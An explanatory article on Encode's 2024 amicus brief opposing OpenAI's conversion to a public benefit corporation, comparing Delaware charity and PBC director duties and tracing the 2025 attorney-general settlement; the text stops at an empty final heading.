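# Encode's Amicus Brief Against OpenAI's Conversion to a Public Benefit Corporation

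## The brief, its authors and the lawsuit it supported

On 27 December 2024 Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, asked a federal court in Oakland, California, to accept a seven-page brief supporting Elon Musk's request to halt the restructuring of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In the brief, attached to its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), Encode argued that control of a technology that might remake society would pass from a charity with a legal duty to its mission to a company that need only balance the public benefit against its stockholders' financial interests. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk's request in March 2025, but the nonprofit kept control of the business when OpenAI completed a revised restructuring that October, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. In May 2026 Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's claims after a jury found that he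 had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

An amicus brief is a written argument that someone outside a case offers to the court. Encode needed the judge's permission to file its brief because OpenAI, Microsoft and two individual defendants did not consent, though Musk's side did. Encode argues that the public has an interest in the safety of advanced AI, that the restructuring would weaken the legal commitments that protect that interest, and that the nonprofit's control over OpenAI is a charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell at any price.

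### OpenAI's structure in 2024 and the plan to change it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a research lab organised as a charity, which must by law serve a public purpose and has no owners who can take its profits. OpenAI, Inc., the Delaware nonprofit that still headed the group in 2024, stated in its certificate of incorporation that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person", a line the judge highlighted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). OpenAI, Inc.'s directors owed a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for the interests or purpose they serve, which in a charity is its mission. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

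In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had raised $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk, plus computing credits and discounts from Amazon, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. By 2019 it expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI, so it set up a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees could take profits up to a cap, and any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. On these terms OpenAI raised over $100 million at first and then $1 billion from Microsoft. The structure was still in place at the end of 2024, when more than 300 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

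On 26 December 2024, the day before Encode filed its brief, OpenAI published its plan to replace that arrangement. (The brief gives this date, but OpenAI's page shows the 27th.) The for-profit would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that its directors must weigh along with the stockholders' interests. The named benefit would be OpenAI's mission. The nonprofit would exchange its existing interest in the business for shares in the new company, at a value set by independent financial advisers.

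OpenAI wanted to convert mainly to raise money. Major companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and OpenAI wrote that it needed "to raise more capital than we'd imagined". Investors were willing to provide it, but at that scale they wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", meaning ordinary shares in an ordinary kind of company. OpenAI also complained that under the old structure the board could not directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission, and the nonprofit could not easily do more than control the for-profit. Under the plan, the nonprofit would become one of the best-resourced in history, with its own staff and leadership, and would work on health care, education and science.

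OpenAI covered the change in control in about half a sentence, writing that the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The rest of the sentence is about the charity's new programmes. The change in control was Encode's entire concern. OpenAI had described control of the company as keeping the nonprofit from more useful work, but Encode thought control was the most useful thing the nonprofit had.

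### Musk's lawsuit and the test for an injunction

Encode filed its brief in a dispute that was several months old and rather bitter. Musk co-founded OpenAI and paid for much of its early work. The judge put his donations at more than $44 million, and OPB put them at $38 million. He left in February 2018 and in 2023 started a competitor, xAI, which was itself a public benefit corporation. In August 2024 he sued, alleging that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had obtained his donations by promising a charity that would put people over profit and had then built a business. An amended complaint in November brought the number of claims to twenty-six and added xAI as a plaintiff and Microsoft as a defendant. The case is called *Musk v. Altman* on the motion and on Encode's brief, and *Musk v. OpenAI* on the judge's order.

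OpenAI replied that Musk lacked standing, the legal right to bring these claims, and that he wanted an unfair advantage for xAI. It also released old messages and said several of them showed Musk himself pushing for a for-profit OpenAI as early as 2017, as Gizmodo's *Godfather of AI Throws Support Behind Elon Musk’s Lawsuit Against OpenAI* recounts.

A case of this size takes years, and OpenAI could have finished restructuring long before a verdict. Hence the request for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops a party from acting until the court decides the case. On 29 November 2024 Musk and Zilis (2024), in *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, asked for four things, with xAI as their co-plaintiff. (Shivon Zilis is a former member of OpenAI's nonprofit.) They wanted the court to bar OpenAI and Microsoft from:

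- making or enforcing agreements under which investors would not fund competitors such as xAI;
- sharing directors, or using sensitive information gained through shared directors;
- furthering the conversion of OpenAI, Inc. to a for-profit enterprise, or transferring its material assets;
- having OpenAI, Inc. do business with companies in which any defendant held a material financial interest.

Encode supported only the third request. It did not explain why, but the others concern competition between AI companies and Altman's alleged self-dealing, and a court could grant all of them without deciding who controls OpenAI.

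Encode narrowed its brief a second time because of the legal test for a preliminary injunction. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 2008 Supreme Court decision, a plaintiff seeking one must establish that they are likely to win the case, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of equities (roughly, which side would suffer more unfairly) favors them, and that the order is in the public interest. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applies this test on a sliding scale, so a strong showing on one factor can make up for a weaker showing on another. The plaintiff still needs at least a fair chance of winning, or questions serious enough to deserve a trial.

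Encode had no special knowledge of most of the factors in that test. Whether Musk would win depended on what he, Altman and Brockman had written to one another between 2015 and 2017, and whether their emails amounted to a binding promise. Harm and hardship were for the parties to prove. The public interest is the one factor on which an outsider may know as much as the litigants, and Encode cited a Ninth Circuit decision, *Stormans v. Selecky* (2009), for the rule that it becomes relevant once an injunction's effects reach beyond them. Musk's lawyers had also left Encode room to add to their case, since their table of contents shows that the public interest took up about one page of a 25-page argument.

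The choice limited what the brief could achieve. Even if Encode had persuaded the judge of every word, Musk could still have lost, because the public interest can't make up for failing to meet the minimum showing on the merits. The brief's realistic use was to help on a sliding scale, where the public interest could add weight to a case that was respectable but no better.

### Encode and its lawyers

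Sneha Revanur founded Encode and is its president. The group was earlier called Encode Justice, and *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a pseudonymous blogger's guide to the court papers, uses that name. Encode told the court that it had over 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries and worked on deepfakes, children's online safety and the oversight of algorithmic weapons. It also said it had contributed to the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and President Biden's executive order on AI. Its best-known work was co-sponsoring SB 1047, a failed California bill that would have required the largest AI companies to take additional steps against catastrophic risks.

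Encode claimed to be "uniquely qualified" to speak for the public because its members belong to the generation that will inherit what OpenAI builds. This is a thin legal credential, since every generation has an interest in survival, but a court does not demand much of an amicus. Encode pointed out that district judges have broad discretion to admit such briefs, and it first cited a case in which Gonzalez Rogers herself had admitted one.

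The filing lists four lawyers from the Los Angeles office of Raines Feldman Littrell LLP: Miles Feldman, Laith Mosely, Joshua Williams and Tyler Whitmer, who signed it. They declared that no party's lawyer had written any part of the brief, and that only Encode and its counsel had contributed money to prepare or submit it. Such declarations are routine, but this one mattered more than most because a win for Musk would also have benefited xAI, and because some of the other opposition to OpenAI's plan came from competitors too. Meta had written to California's attorney general that month to warn of "a dangerous precedent", according to SiliconANGLE's *Encode and the ‘godfather of AI’ join Elon Musk’s bid* (2025). The declaration covers only this brief, and the rules did not require Encode to disclose who funds its work in general.

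### The first argument: AI safety as a public interest

Encode's brief opens with a sentence that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had endorsed. It comes from a one-line statement published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed the statement, as did many prominent researchers. His signature made it hard for OpenAI to argue in court that the danger was imaginary.

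Encode wrote that people need not believe AI poses an existential threat to see a public interest in making it safe. It listed algorithmic bias, disinformation, the erosion of democracy and the loss of jobs as harms that people already faced, and then cited opinion polls.

| Pollster, as Encode cited it | Finding |
|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, late 2023 | 52% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life; 10% more excited than concerned |
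| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) | 86% of voters believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event |
| AIPI, same poll | 70% agree that the world should give the danger of extinction from AI the kind of priority it gives pandemics and nuclear war |

These figures are weaker evidence than Encode suggested. AIPI was not a disinterested pollster, since it released its poll to announce its own launch as an institute that would "advocate for responsible AI policies". The 70% figure measures agreement with wording very close to that of the 2023 statement, which most people would find hard to reject when a pollster reads it out. The Pew result is more reliable, but none of the three findings concerns corporate structure, and a person can worry a great deal about AI without having a view on whether a nonprofit board or a PBC's directors should run OpenAI.

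That weakness probably did Encode little harm, since nobody in the case was arguing against AI safety. OpenAI's own post names safety as part of what its mission requires. Showing that safety depends on the company's legal form was harder than making the first argument, and Encode needed Delaware law to do it.

### Hinton and Russell

Most of the press attention went to two scientists whose statements do not appear in the brief. Geoffrey Hinton, emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at Berkeley, where he directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Both gave their views in a press release that Encode (2024) issued on 29 December. Encode wrote there that it had filed the brief "today", but the court's stamp is from the 27th. Neither man signed the brief. The closest the brief comes to mentioning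 Hinton is a reference to "recent winners of Nobel Prizes" among the people who had signed the extinction statement.

Hinton said that OpenAI had made safety commitments in its charter and received tax and other benefits as a nonprofit, and that "allowing it to tear all of that up when it becomes inconvenient" would send a very bad message to others in the field. He did not discuss what a PBC's directors may or may not do, and he did not mention Musk, although Gizmodo reported in its headline that he was supporting Musk's lawsuit. Judging by his own words, he supported holding OpenAI to the terms on which it started.

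Russell's argument was closer to the brief's. He said the board was surrendering, along with an ownership interest, its ability to prevent OpenAI from exposing humanity to existential risk, and with it "its own reason for existing in the first place". He went further than Encode's lawyers in calling it abhorrent that human existence should depend "only" on investors' profit-and-loss calculations. The lawyers accepted that a PBC's directors would have to weigh the public benefit as well as investors' returns, but objected that this was a much weaker duty than the one OpenAI's directors already had.

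## The duty to humanity and the duty to balance

Encode's main legal argument takes up about two pages of its brief. It compares the directors of a charity with the directors of a PBC under Delaware law, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. The directors of a Delaware charity have a special duty to advance its charitable purpose, and OpenAI has itself declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".
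2. The directors of a PBC need only balance the public benefit against the stockholders' financial interests.
3. A PBC's directors owe no duty to the people who stand to gain from the public benefit.
4. So if a PBC took control of OpenAI's operations, the duty to humanity "would evaporate".

Encode took the line about humanity from the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles on the company's website. It also quoted OpenAI's assurance that under the capped-profit structure each director still had to act "in furtherance of its mission". Encode's lawyers wrote that this was more than public relations because Delaware law required it. They were mostly right about the law but left out several parts of it, including some that would have helped them.

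### What a charity's directors owe

Encode relied on two cases, and in both of them the people complaining about a charity's directors lost.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) concerned a family foundation built on a five-and-dime fortune. Fred Kirby, its only remaining member, could choose new members, who elected the directors. In 1984 he secretly made his wife and four children members. When his three siblings tried to take those memberships in 1986, Fred's family voted them off the board. The siblings sued, joined by Delaware's attorney general, who also challenged the foundation's swap of its shares in Alleghany, a company Fred chaired, for shares in American Express. The court rejected every claim.

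Encode quoted the court's statement that those who control a charity "have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", but not the preceding sentence, in which the court wrote that judges cannot second-guess a charity's valid decisions, just as they cannot question the business judgment of a company's directors. The attorney general had wanted the court to apply trust law, which all but forbids self-dealing. The court refused because the founder had chosen to set up a corporation, which OpenAI, Inc. also is, and so had chosen the more flexible rules of corporate law.

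In *Bishop Gassis v. Corkery* (2014), six of the eight directors of a charity for the people of Sudan had voted to remove its chairman, a Catholic bishop. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, held that the board owed its duties to the charity's Sudanese beneficiaries and not to him. The court presumed that the directors had used sound business judgment and found that the bishop had no evidence to the contrary.

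The duty is real, but courts give directors a lot of discretion in carrying it out. They would probably give even more discretion to a board whose beneficiaries are all of humanity, since it can defend almost any decision as good for humanity on the whole.

Encode missed a limit that the court set later in *Oberly*, where it wrote that any action posing "a palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's goals would exceed the charity's legal powers. *An Open Letter*, from the Not For Private Gain campaign against the restructuring, later used this test and argued that removing nonprofit control would fail it. The facts of *Oberly* also help the campaigners. Alleghany shares made up 80% of the foundation's assets, yet the court held that the foundation's members did not have to approve the swap, because the foundation was in the "business" of holding investments and giving away the profits.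 It had exchanged one portfolio for another. OpenAI, Inc. did not exist to hold a portfolio, so exchanging control of an AI company for shares in one would have changed what the charity did.

### What a PBC's directors owe

The rules for PBCs are in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. Section 365(a) requires directors to balance three things:

- the stockholders' pecuniary interests;
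- the best interests of people "materially affected by the corporation's conduct";
- the public benefit that the company's charter names.

Encode mentioned the stockholders and the public benefit but left out the people affected. That is an odd omission for a group worried about catastrophe, because if OpenAI's technology is as dangerous as Encode argued, nearly everyone is materially affected by it. Directors would have to consider those people's interests even if the charter described the public benefit narrowly. Still, the omission doesn't defeat the argument, because the statute assigns no weights to the three interests and doesn't put safety first.

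Encode claimed that a PBC's directors owe "no duty to the public at all" and quoted section 365(b) in a footnote as support. The claim is a little broad, because the section rules out only duties to a person that arise from the public benefit provisions. Other laws, such as those on negligence and product safety, still apply. But Encode was right on the point that mattered, since someone harmed by a reckless product launch could not sue the directors for balancing badly.

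Encode's quotation leaves out the rest of the sentence, which treats directors as having met their duties to the stockholders and the corporation if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A decision fails that last condition only if no sensible person would have made it. Section 365(c) protects directors further. Unless they have a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise, failing to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules that govern directors' personal liability and the company's power to cover their costs, so directors who balance badly will seldom bear the financial cost themselves.

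This protection applies whether directors favor safety or profit. Suppose a PBC's engineers find that a new model could help people make weapons, just as a competitor is about to launch a similar one. A stockholder who sues the directors will have trouble winning if they hold the model back for six months and lose billions in revenue, and about as much trouble if they release it because the company needs the money.

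A charity's directors might also release the model, but they could not justify it by the stockholders' need for a return. They would have to argue that the release served the mission, perhaps because the revenue would pay for safety research. With careful minutes and good lawyers, they could probably defend that argument. The duties do differ, but the difference would matter more to a director who sincerely wanted to follow the law than to one who only wanted a legal justification for the release.

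Encode also overstated its case by saying the duty to humanity would "evaporate." OpenAI, Inc. would have survived the restructuring, and its directors would have kept their duty to the mission. Delaware does not allow a nonprofit corporation to merge with a PBC. But the directors' duty would have covered only what the charity still had, mainly its shares and grants, while the people deciding which models to build and release would have been under the weaker duty to balance. Encode could have made this narrower claim without weakening its argument much.

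### Who can go to court

Encode ended its argument by calling the future company "a for-profit enterprise with no enforceable commitment to safety". It did not cite section 367, which determines who can enforce the balancing duty.

Under that section, plaintiffs can sue over balancing only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth of shares when that is less than 2%. Open Casebook, an online law textbook, points out that ordinary Delaware corporations have no minimum holding for derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf. Delaware has thus made the one duty that sets a PBC apart harder to enforce than the duties of an ordinary company's directors.

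The rule became stricter in 2020. The earlier version, in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), provided only that stockholders above the threshold "may maintain" a derivative suit, so one could argue that others could bring a different kind of case. The current wording covers "any other type of action". On its face, it excludes even the attorney general unless the state owns enough shares.

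If a PBC worth $500 billion is private, suing requires a 2% stake, worth $10 billion, so only the very largest investors, or a group of them, could do it. Once the company is listed, a $2 million stake is enough, which is 0.0004% of the company. This lower threshold applies to any listed PBC worth more than $100 million, including every important AI company that lists as a PBC.

Anthropic, the PBC that makes the AI model Claude, filed to go public in 2026. Going public brings new pressure for profits that will test the company's commitment to humanity's benefit, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Going public also lets far more of a PBC's stockholders sue.

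Stockholders might not use their right to sue to protect safety. Their returns are one of the three interests that directors must balance, so an investor could also sue because the directors had spent too much on safety and too little on growth. People without shares may not learn how the directors are balancing these interests. A PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on its progress towards the public benefit, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

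Ordinary members of the public generally can't enforce the charity's duty either, which weakens the support these points seem to give Encode. In *Oberly* the attorney general himself complained that it was unfair to make beneficiaries depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court replied that Delaware law gives him the job, and that when he lets a transaction pass he in effect ratifies it on the beneficiaries' behalf.

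The rule still holds. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc.* (2026), a magistrate restated the attorney general's responsibility while considering a widow's request to backdate her election as a foundation's director. She wanted to validate about $80,000 of gifts she had made without authority, and the attorney general objected to the date. The magistrate also quoted an older rule that neither donors who have given up all interest in their money nor their heirs have standing to challenge how it is used.

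| | Delaware charity | Delaware PBC |
|---|---|---|
| What directors must serve | The charitable purpose | A balance of stockholders' returns, the interests of people affected and the named public benefit |
| Who can sue over that duty | The attorney general and, in some disputes, ousted directors | Stockholders with 2% of the shares, or $2 million of shares in a listed company |
| Whether the public can sue | Generally no | No |
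| How closely courts look | They defer to business judgment, except over self-dealing or a clear threat to the purpose | They accept any informed, disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve |

The restructuring would therefore have made stockholders, rather than a public officer, the enforcers of the duty that governed OpenAI's operations. An attorney general has no financial stake in the company, but has a limited budget and many other responsibilities, and under *Oberly* inaction amounts to consent. Large stockholders can afford lawyers and have strong reasons to watch the company closely, mostly because they want it to make money. Encode would have been accurate if it had written that nobody with a duty to the public could enforce the new company's commitment.

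### What a charter can add and a vote can remove

Section 365 sets minimum duties for directors, and a company's charter can impose stricter ones. Even Not For Private Gain, which criticized the restructuring, accepted this in a 2025 letter. It warned that the PBC's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the charter changed their default obligations.

The charter did change the directors' duties on safety. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose the restructuring on the condition that the PBC's directors consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues, according to Delaware News (2025). The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) contains the same requirement. Not For Private Gain (2026) counted twenty concessions in these agreements and called this one the most important.

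OpenAI had offered no such clause in December 2024, so Encode reasonably judged the plan by the statutory default. But the later charter shows that the PBC form was never the whole problem, because a PBC can put safety ahead of profit if someone with enough leverage insists on it.

A nonprofit can also enforce the balancing duty as a stockholder. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the new company, according to Fortune (2026), and needs only 2% to do this. Its directors still have a charity's duty to the mission, and the attorney general can still hold them accountable, so a public officer keeps some indirect influence over the PBC. The weakness is that a foundation with so much of its wealth in one company has its own reasons to want that company to prosper.

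Charter terms last only as long as the people with the power to change them want to keep them, and Delaware has made it easier to stop being a PBC. Until July 2020, becoming a PBC or ceasing to be one required the votes of two-thirds of the shares. Stockholders who objected could also claim appraisal rights, under which a court would set a fair value on their shares and the company would pay them in cash. The legislature then removed these appraisal rights and lowered the required vote to a simple majority. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020) explained that the lower vote applied both to becoming a PBC and to ceasing to be one. *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020), from the law firm Potter Anderson, presented the changes as good news for companies that wanted to become PBCs.

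Perhaps the best argument Encode didn't make is that stockholders can remove the public benefit, and with it the duty to balance. Under the default rules, this takes a board proposal and the votes of just over half the shares. A charter can require a larger vote or give one stockholder a veto, but someone has to insist on including those terms.

Musk set up his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. Nevada law required an outsider to assess the company's effect on society every year and required the company to publish a report, according to The Decoder. xAI dropped the status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relayed a CNBC report based on state records. Six months later, xAI was among the plaintiffs asking the court to stop OpenAI's conversion. Because xAI was a Nevada company,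 its case isn't evidence about Delaware's voting rules. It does show that a company can end a public commitment with little notice, since the news came out only the following year.

### Whether legal structures hold under financial pressure

Encode assumed that a company's legal form affects what it does. Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University, tested that assumption in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), written for the AI Now Institute, which researches AI and the public interest. She compared the structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct. Google is an ordinary for-profit corporation, OpenAI has gone from nonprofit to capped-profit to PBC, and Anthropic combines a PBC with a separate trust. She concluded that despite these differences they "all ultimately move to the beat of the market", and that financial interest wins when it conflicts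 with the mission.

The comparison undercuts OpenAI's assurance in the 2024 dispute that a PBC would carry the mission forward, but it also suggests that the structure Encode wanted to preserve was less effective than Encode believed. However, the sample is only three companies, all of which need enormous amounts of capital, so it cannot show how a well-enforced charitable duty would work at a company that needed less.

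*Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), a summary that the institute published two weeks earlier, says that going public will further weaken the incentive to put mission above profit, but will also make shareholder activism possible and subject companies to the stricter accountability requirements of securities law. Advocates can use both to hold a company to its commitments. Stockholders are therefore more useful to the public than Encode's brief suggests, although mainly after a company has gone public.

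Other legal scholars share her doubts but see a different source of pressure. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, also concluded that OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures may be poorly equipped to ensure safety, mainly because of what it calls "superstakeholders". AI start-ups depend on scarce talent and on large technology companies' resources, so they need to worry about everyone they pay in equity as well as traditional stockholders. Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, discuss requiring AI start-ups, whatever their legal form, to have a board committee on security and safety.

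If the Harvard analysis is right, a charity's board faces much the same pressure as a PBC's. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control when it fired Altman in November 2023, but it took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

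## Nonprofit control as a safeguard and as an asset

Encode's remaining arguments are about nonprofit control, the nonprofit's power to direct OpenAI's operating companies. Encode said this power made possible, for example, a promise to help a safer rival and a way to cancel investors' equity. It also argued that the control was itself a charitable asset that no buyer could afford.

### The promise to assist a rival

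In its Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It worried that a race towards AGI would leave no time for safety precautions. Encode asked how a for-profit company that had to seek a return for investors could legally help a competitor.

An outsider probably could never have enforced the promise. A rival that OpenAI refused to help would have had no contract to sue on. The nonprofit's directors would also have decided which projects were value-aligned and close enough to AGI to trigger the promise. An attorney general could have argued that the mission required the directors to keep it, but under *Oberly* a court would have deferred heavily to the directors' judgment.

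When OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, it announced that all investors and employees signed agreements putting the company's obligation to the Charter ahead of their own financial stakes, as the open letter Not for Private Gain (2025) pointed out. Asked that year why OpenAI had not become a PBC, Greg Brockman replied that it needed custom rules, including a "fiduciary duty to the charter". The agreements protected the board if it chose to assist a rival, but didn't oblige it to do so.

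A PBC's directors could probably defend keeping the promise too, because they must balance investors' returns against other interests, which would include OpenAI's mission. OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI. Directors who had studied the question and had no stake in the rival could rely on that sentence. But they could break the promise almost as safely by deciding that the rival wasn't careful enough.

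The question may soon become practical. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. In September the promise was still on OpenAI's website, but the company had given little sign of how it now viewed that promise.

### The power to cancel equity

Encode took its second example from an October 2022 text message by Altman, which OpenAI published in December 2024. Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "also lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". A board with this power could remove everyone's financial reason for launching a dangerous system.

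The evidence for the power to cancel investors' stakes is thin, because it comes from a text message and Encode cited no contract that contained such a term. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI wrote that it had told investors that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and that it could reinvest all its cash and never pay them. That is much weaker than a power to cancel their stakes. Encode's allies did not include this power among the six safeguards they listed as at risk in their 2025 open letter.

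The nonprofit's control would also have been hard to use. OpenAI's employees held equity too, and most of them had threatened to leave in 2023 after the board fired Sam Altman.

Encode was right, though, that the restructuring would end the power. Investors in the new company hold ordinary stock, and a Delaware corporation's board cannot simply cancel stock that people have paid for. The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' profits.

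### Whether control has a price

Encode's third argument relied on OpenAI's own predictions. OpenAI had warned investors that it might be difficult to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world", and Altman had said that AGI would "get built exactly once". Encode reasoned that if these predictions were right, the nonprofit's control over how AGI was built was "priceless", and no sum could compensate the nonprofit for losing it.

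Shares in an AI company would be poor compensation to a nonprofit for giving up control if AGI made money less important, which is also when control would matter most.

But Encode's argument depends on taking some very grand statements literally. The line about money comes from a warning that investors should think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation", and companies tend to issue such warnings freely. Altman has also stopped talking as if AGI will be built once. In a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published in May, he wrote that the capped-profit structure made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". If several companies can build AGI, controlling one of them is still very valuable but doesn't determine how the technology turns out.

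Taken strictly, "priceless" is also too broad a claim, because it would stop the nonprofit from handing control to a better-run charity or a public body, however beneficial that might be. It also fits poorly with OpenAI's promise to assist a rival, which accepted that humanity might be better off if OpenAI gave up its lead. Encode's final sentence is narrower than its heading and objects only to a transfer to a for-profit "with no enforceable commitment to safety". That objection is still sound, but it concerns the buyer and has little to do with the price.

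Not for Private Gain made a stronger version of the argument. It wrote that the core question was whether giving up control would advance the charity's purpose, not whether the charity would receive fair market value. It compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pursue other good works. It also cited a 2002 Pennsylvania case in which the attorney general sued to stop the Hershey charitable trust from selling its controlling interest in Hershey Foods, and the court found that even a premium for control would be inadequate. The case supports the argument, but the decision relied partly on a "symbiotic relationship" between the trust and the company, and it doesn't bind courts in Delaware or California.

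The campaign also noticed, as Encode had not, that OpenAI planned to exchange the nonprofit's economic interest for shares and had put no dollar value on control. Someone who doubts that control is priceless could still object to valuing it at zero. OpenAI told California's attorney general that the nonprofit's charitable assets were "principally" its equity stakes, which suggests that the company didn't see control as something to be paid for.

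### From the court to the attorneys general

The judge could act on these arguments from Encode only if Musk's own case was strong enough. State attorneys general don't need his lawsuit to act, because supervising charities is part of their job. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing OpenAI's plan on 9 October 2024, eleven weeks before Encode filed its brief, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

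The April 2025 open letter "Not For Private Gain" was addressed to Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Its main authors were Page Hedley, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI; Sunny Gandhi, Encode's political director; and Tyler Whitmer, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*. Whitmer, who had signed Encode's brief as its lawyer, signed the letter for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Hinton and Russell also signed. Hinton said he was happy to see an effort to hold OpenAI to its mission that "does not involve Elon Musk", MarketBeat reported.

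On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The business would still become a PBC, with ordinary stock instead of capped profits. OpenAI credited civic leaders and its discussions with the two attorneys general, and Jennings's office later wrote that the change followed "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Neither account mentions Encode's brief. The open letter had been public for only a couple of weeks, so it's hard to say how much either document contributed to the change.

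The reversal weakened OpenAI's original case for giving up nonprofit control. In December it had stressed what investors wanted, but Altman now said the new plan worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. In its letter to Bonta ten days later, OpenAI wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because it couldn't offer traditional, easily understood equity. OpenAI could offer that kind of equity without giving up nonprofit control.

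Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure. Critics disagreed. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* reports that, by Not For Private Gain's count, the plan would still remove five of six safeguards, and the nonprofit would license OpenAI's core technology without owning it. Although the nonprofit had kept its control, OpenAI's letter confirmed that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against stockholders' interests, the weaker duty that Encode had objected to.

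The campaign therefore continued in August, when more than 100 people and groups, including Hinton, signed a letter demanding more transparency from OpenAI. Encode (2025) announced that the organisers included the main writers of "Not For Private Gain" and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofit, philanthropic and labor groups.

### The October 2025 terms

Jennings and Bonta allowed the restructuring to go ahead in October 2025, subject to conditions set out in Jennings's statement and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters.

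| Subject | Terms | Encode's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The Foundation holds about 26% and gets more shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone | Left standing, since Encode argued that money could not replace control |
| The PBC's board | The Foundation alone appoints the directors and can also remove them | Met, for as long as the Foundation keeps its special stock |
| Directors' duties | On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission | Met in part, since they balance interests on everything else |
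| Safety committee | A committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model | Met in part, since its members are part-time directors |
| Notice | The Foundation must tell California's attorney general 21 days before agreeing to a change of control or of mission | Met in part, since notice is not a veto |
| Promise to assist a rival | The PBC must publish the Charter and use its principles | Met in part, since nobody has explained how the promise would work |
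| Cancelling equity | None | Left standing |

The Foundation's power over the board comes from special shares called Class N stock, not from its 26% equity stake. It could sell that whole stake and still control the board, as Bracy (2026) observed in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, a commentary written with Orson Aguilar, a fellow member of EyesOnOpenAI. That is better protection than Encode could have expected in 2024, but it has two gaps. The Foundation's board may decide to give up the Class N stock. Also, both attorneys general described the power to appoint directors as "sole", but neither used that word for the power to remove them, so other stockholders may be able to remove directors too.

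The rule on safety addresses Encode's complaint about balancing where it matters most, but how far it does so depends on what counts as a safety issue. Bracy and Aguilar noted that the company's charter doesn't define safety and security decisions. Holding back a model that could help people make weapons surely qualifies. Stopping work to assist a rival might too, but OpenAI's directors could argue that it was a business decision and weigh the stockholders' losses.

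The safety committee can require OpenAI to hold back a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit its release. This power is a more practical way to stop a dangerous product than cancelling everyone's equity, because a committee might actually use it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the PBC's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.

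Encode's phrase "no enforceable commitment to safety" is no longer accurate. The California memorandum is an agreement with Attorney General Bonta that neither side can end alone, and the San Francisco Superior Court would hear any dispute over it. Bonta may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review major changes. Enforcement still depends on his decision to act, and the public can't compel him to.

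### How the terms have worked

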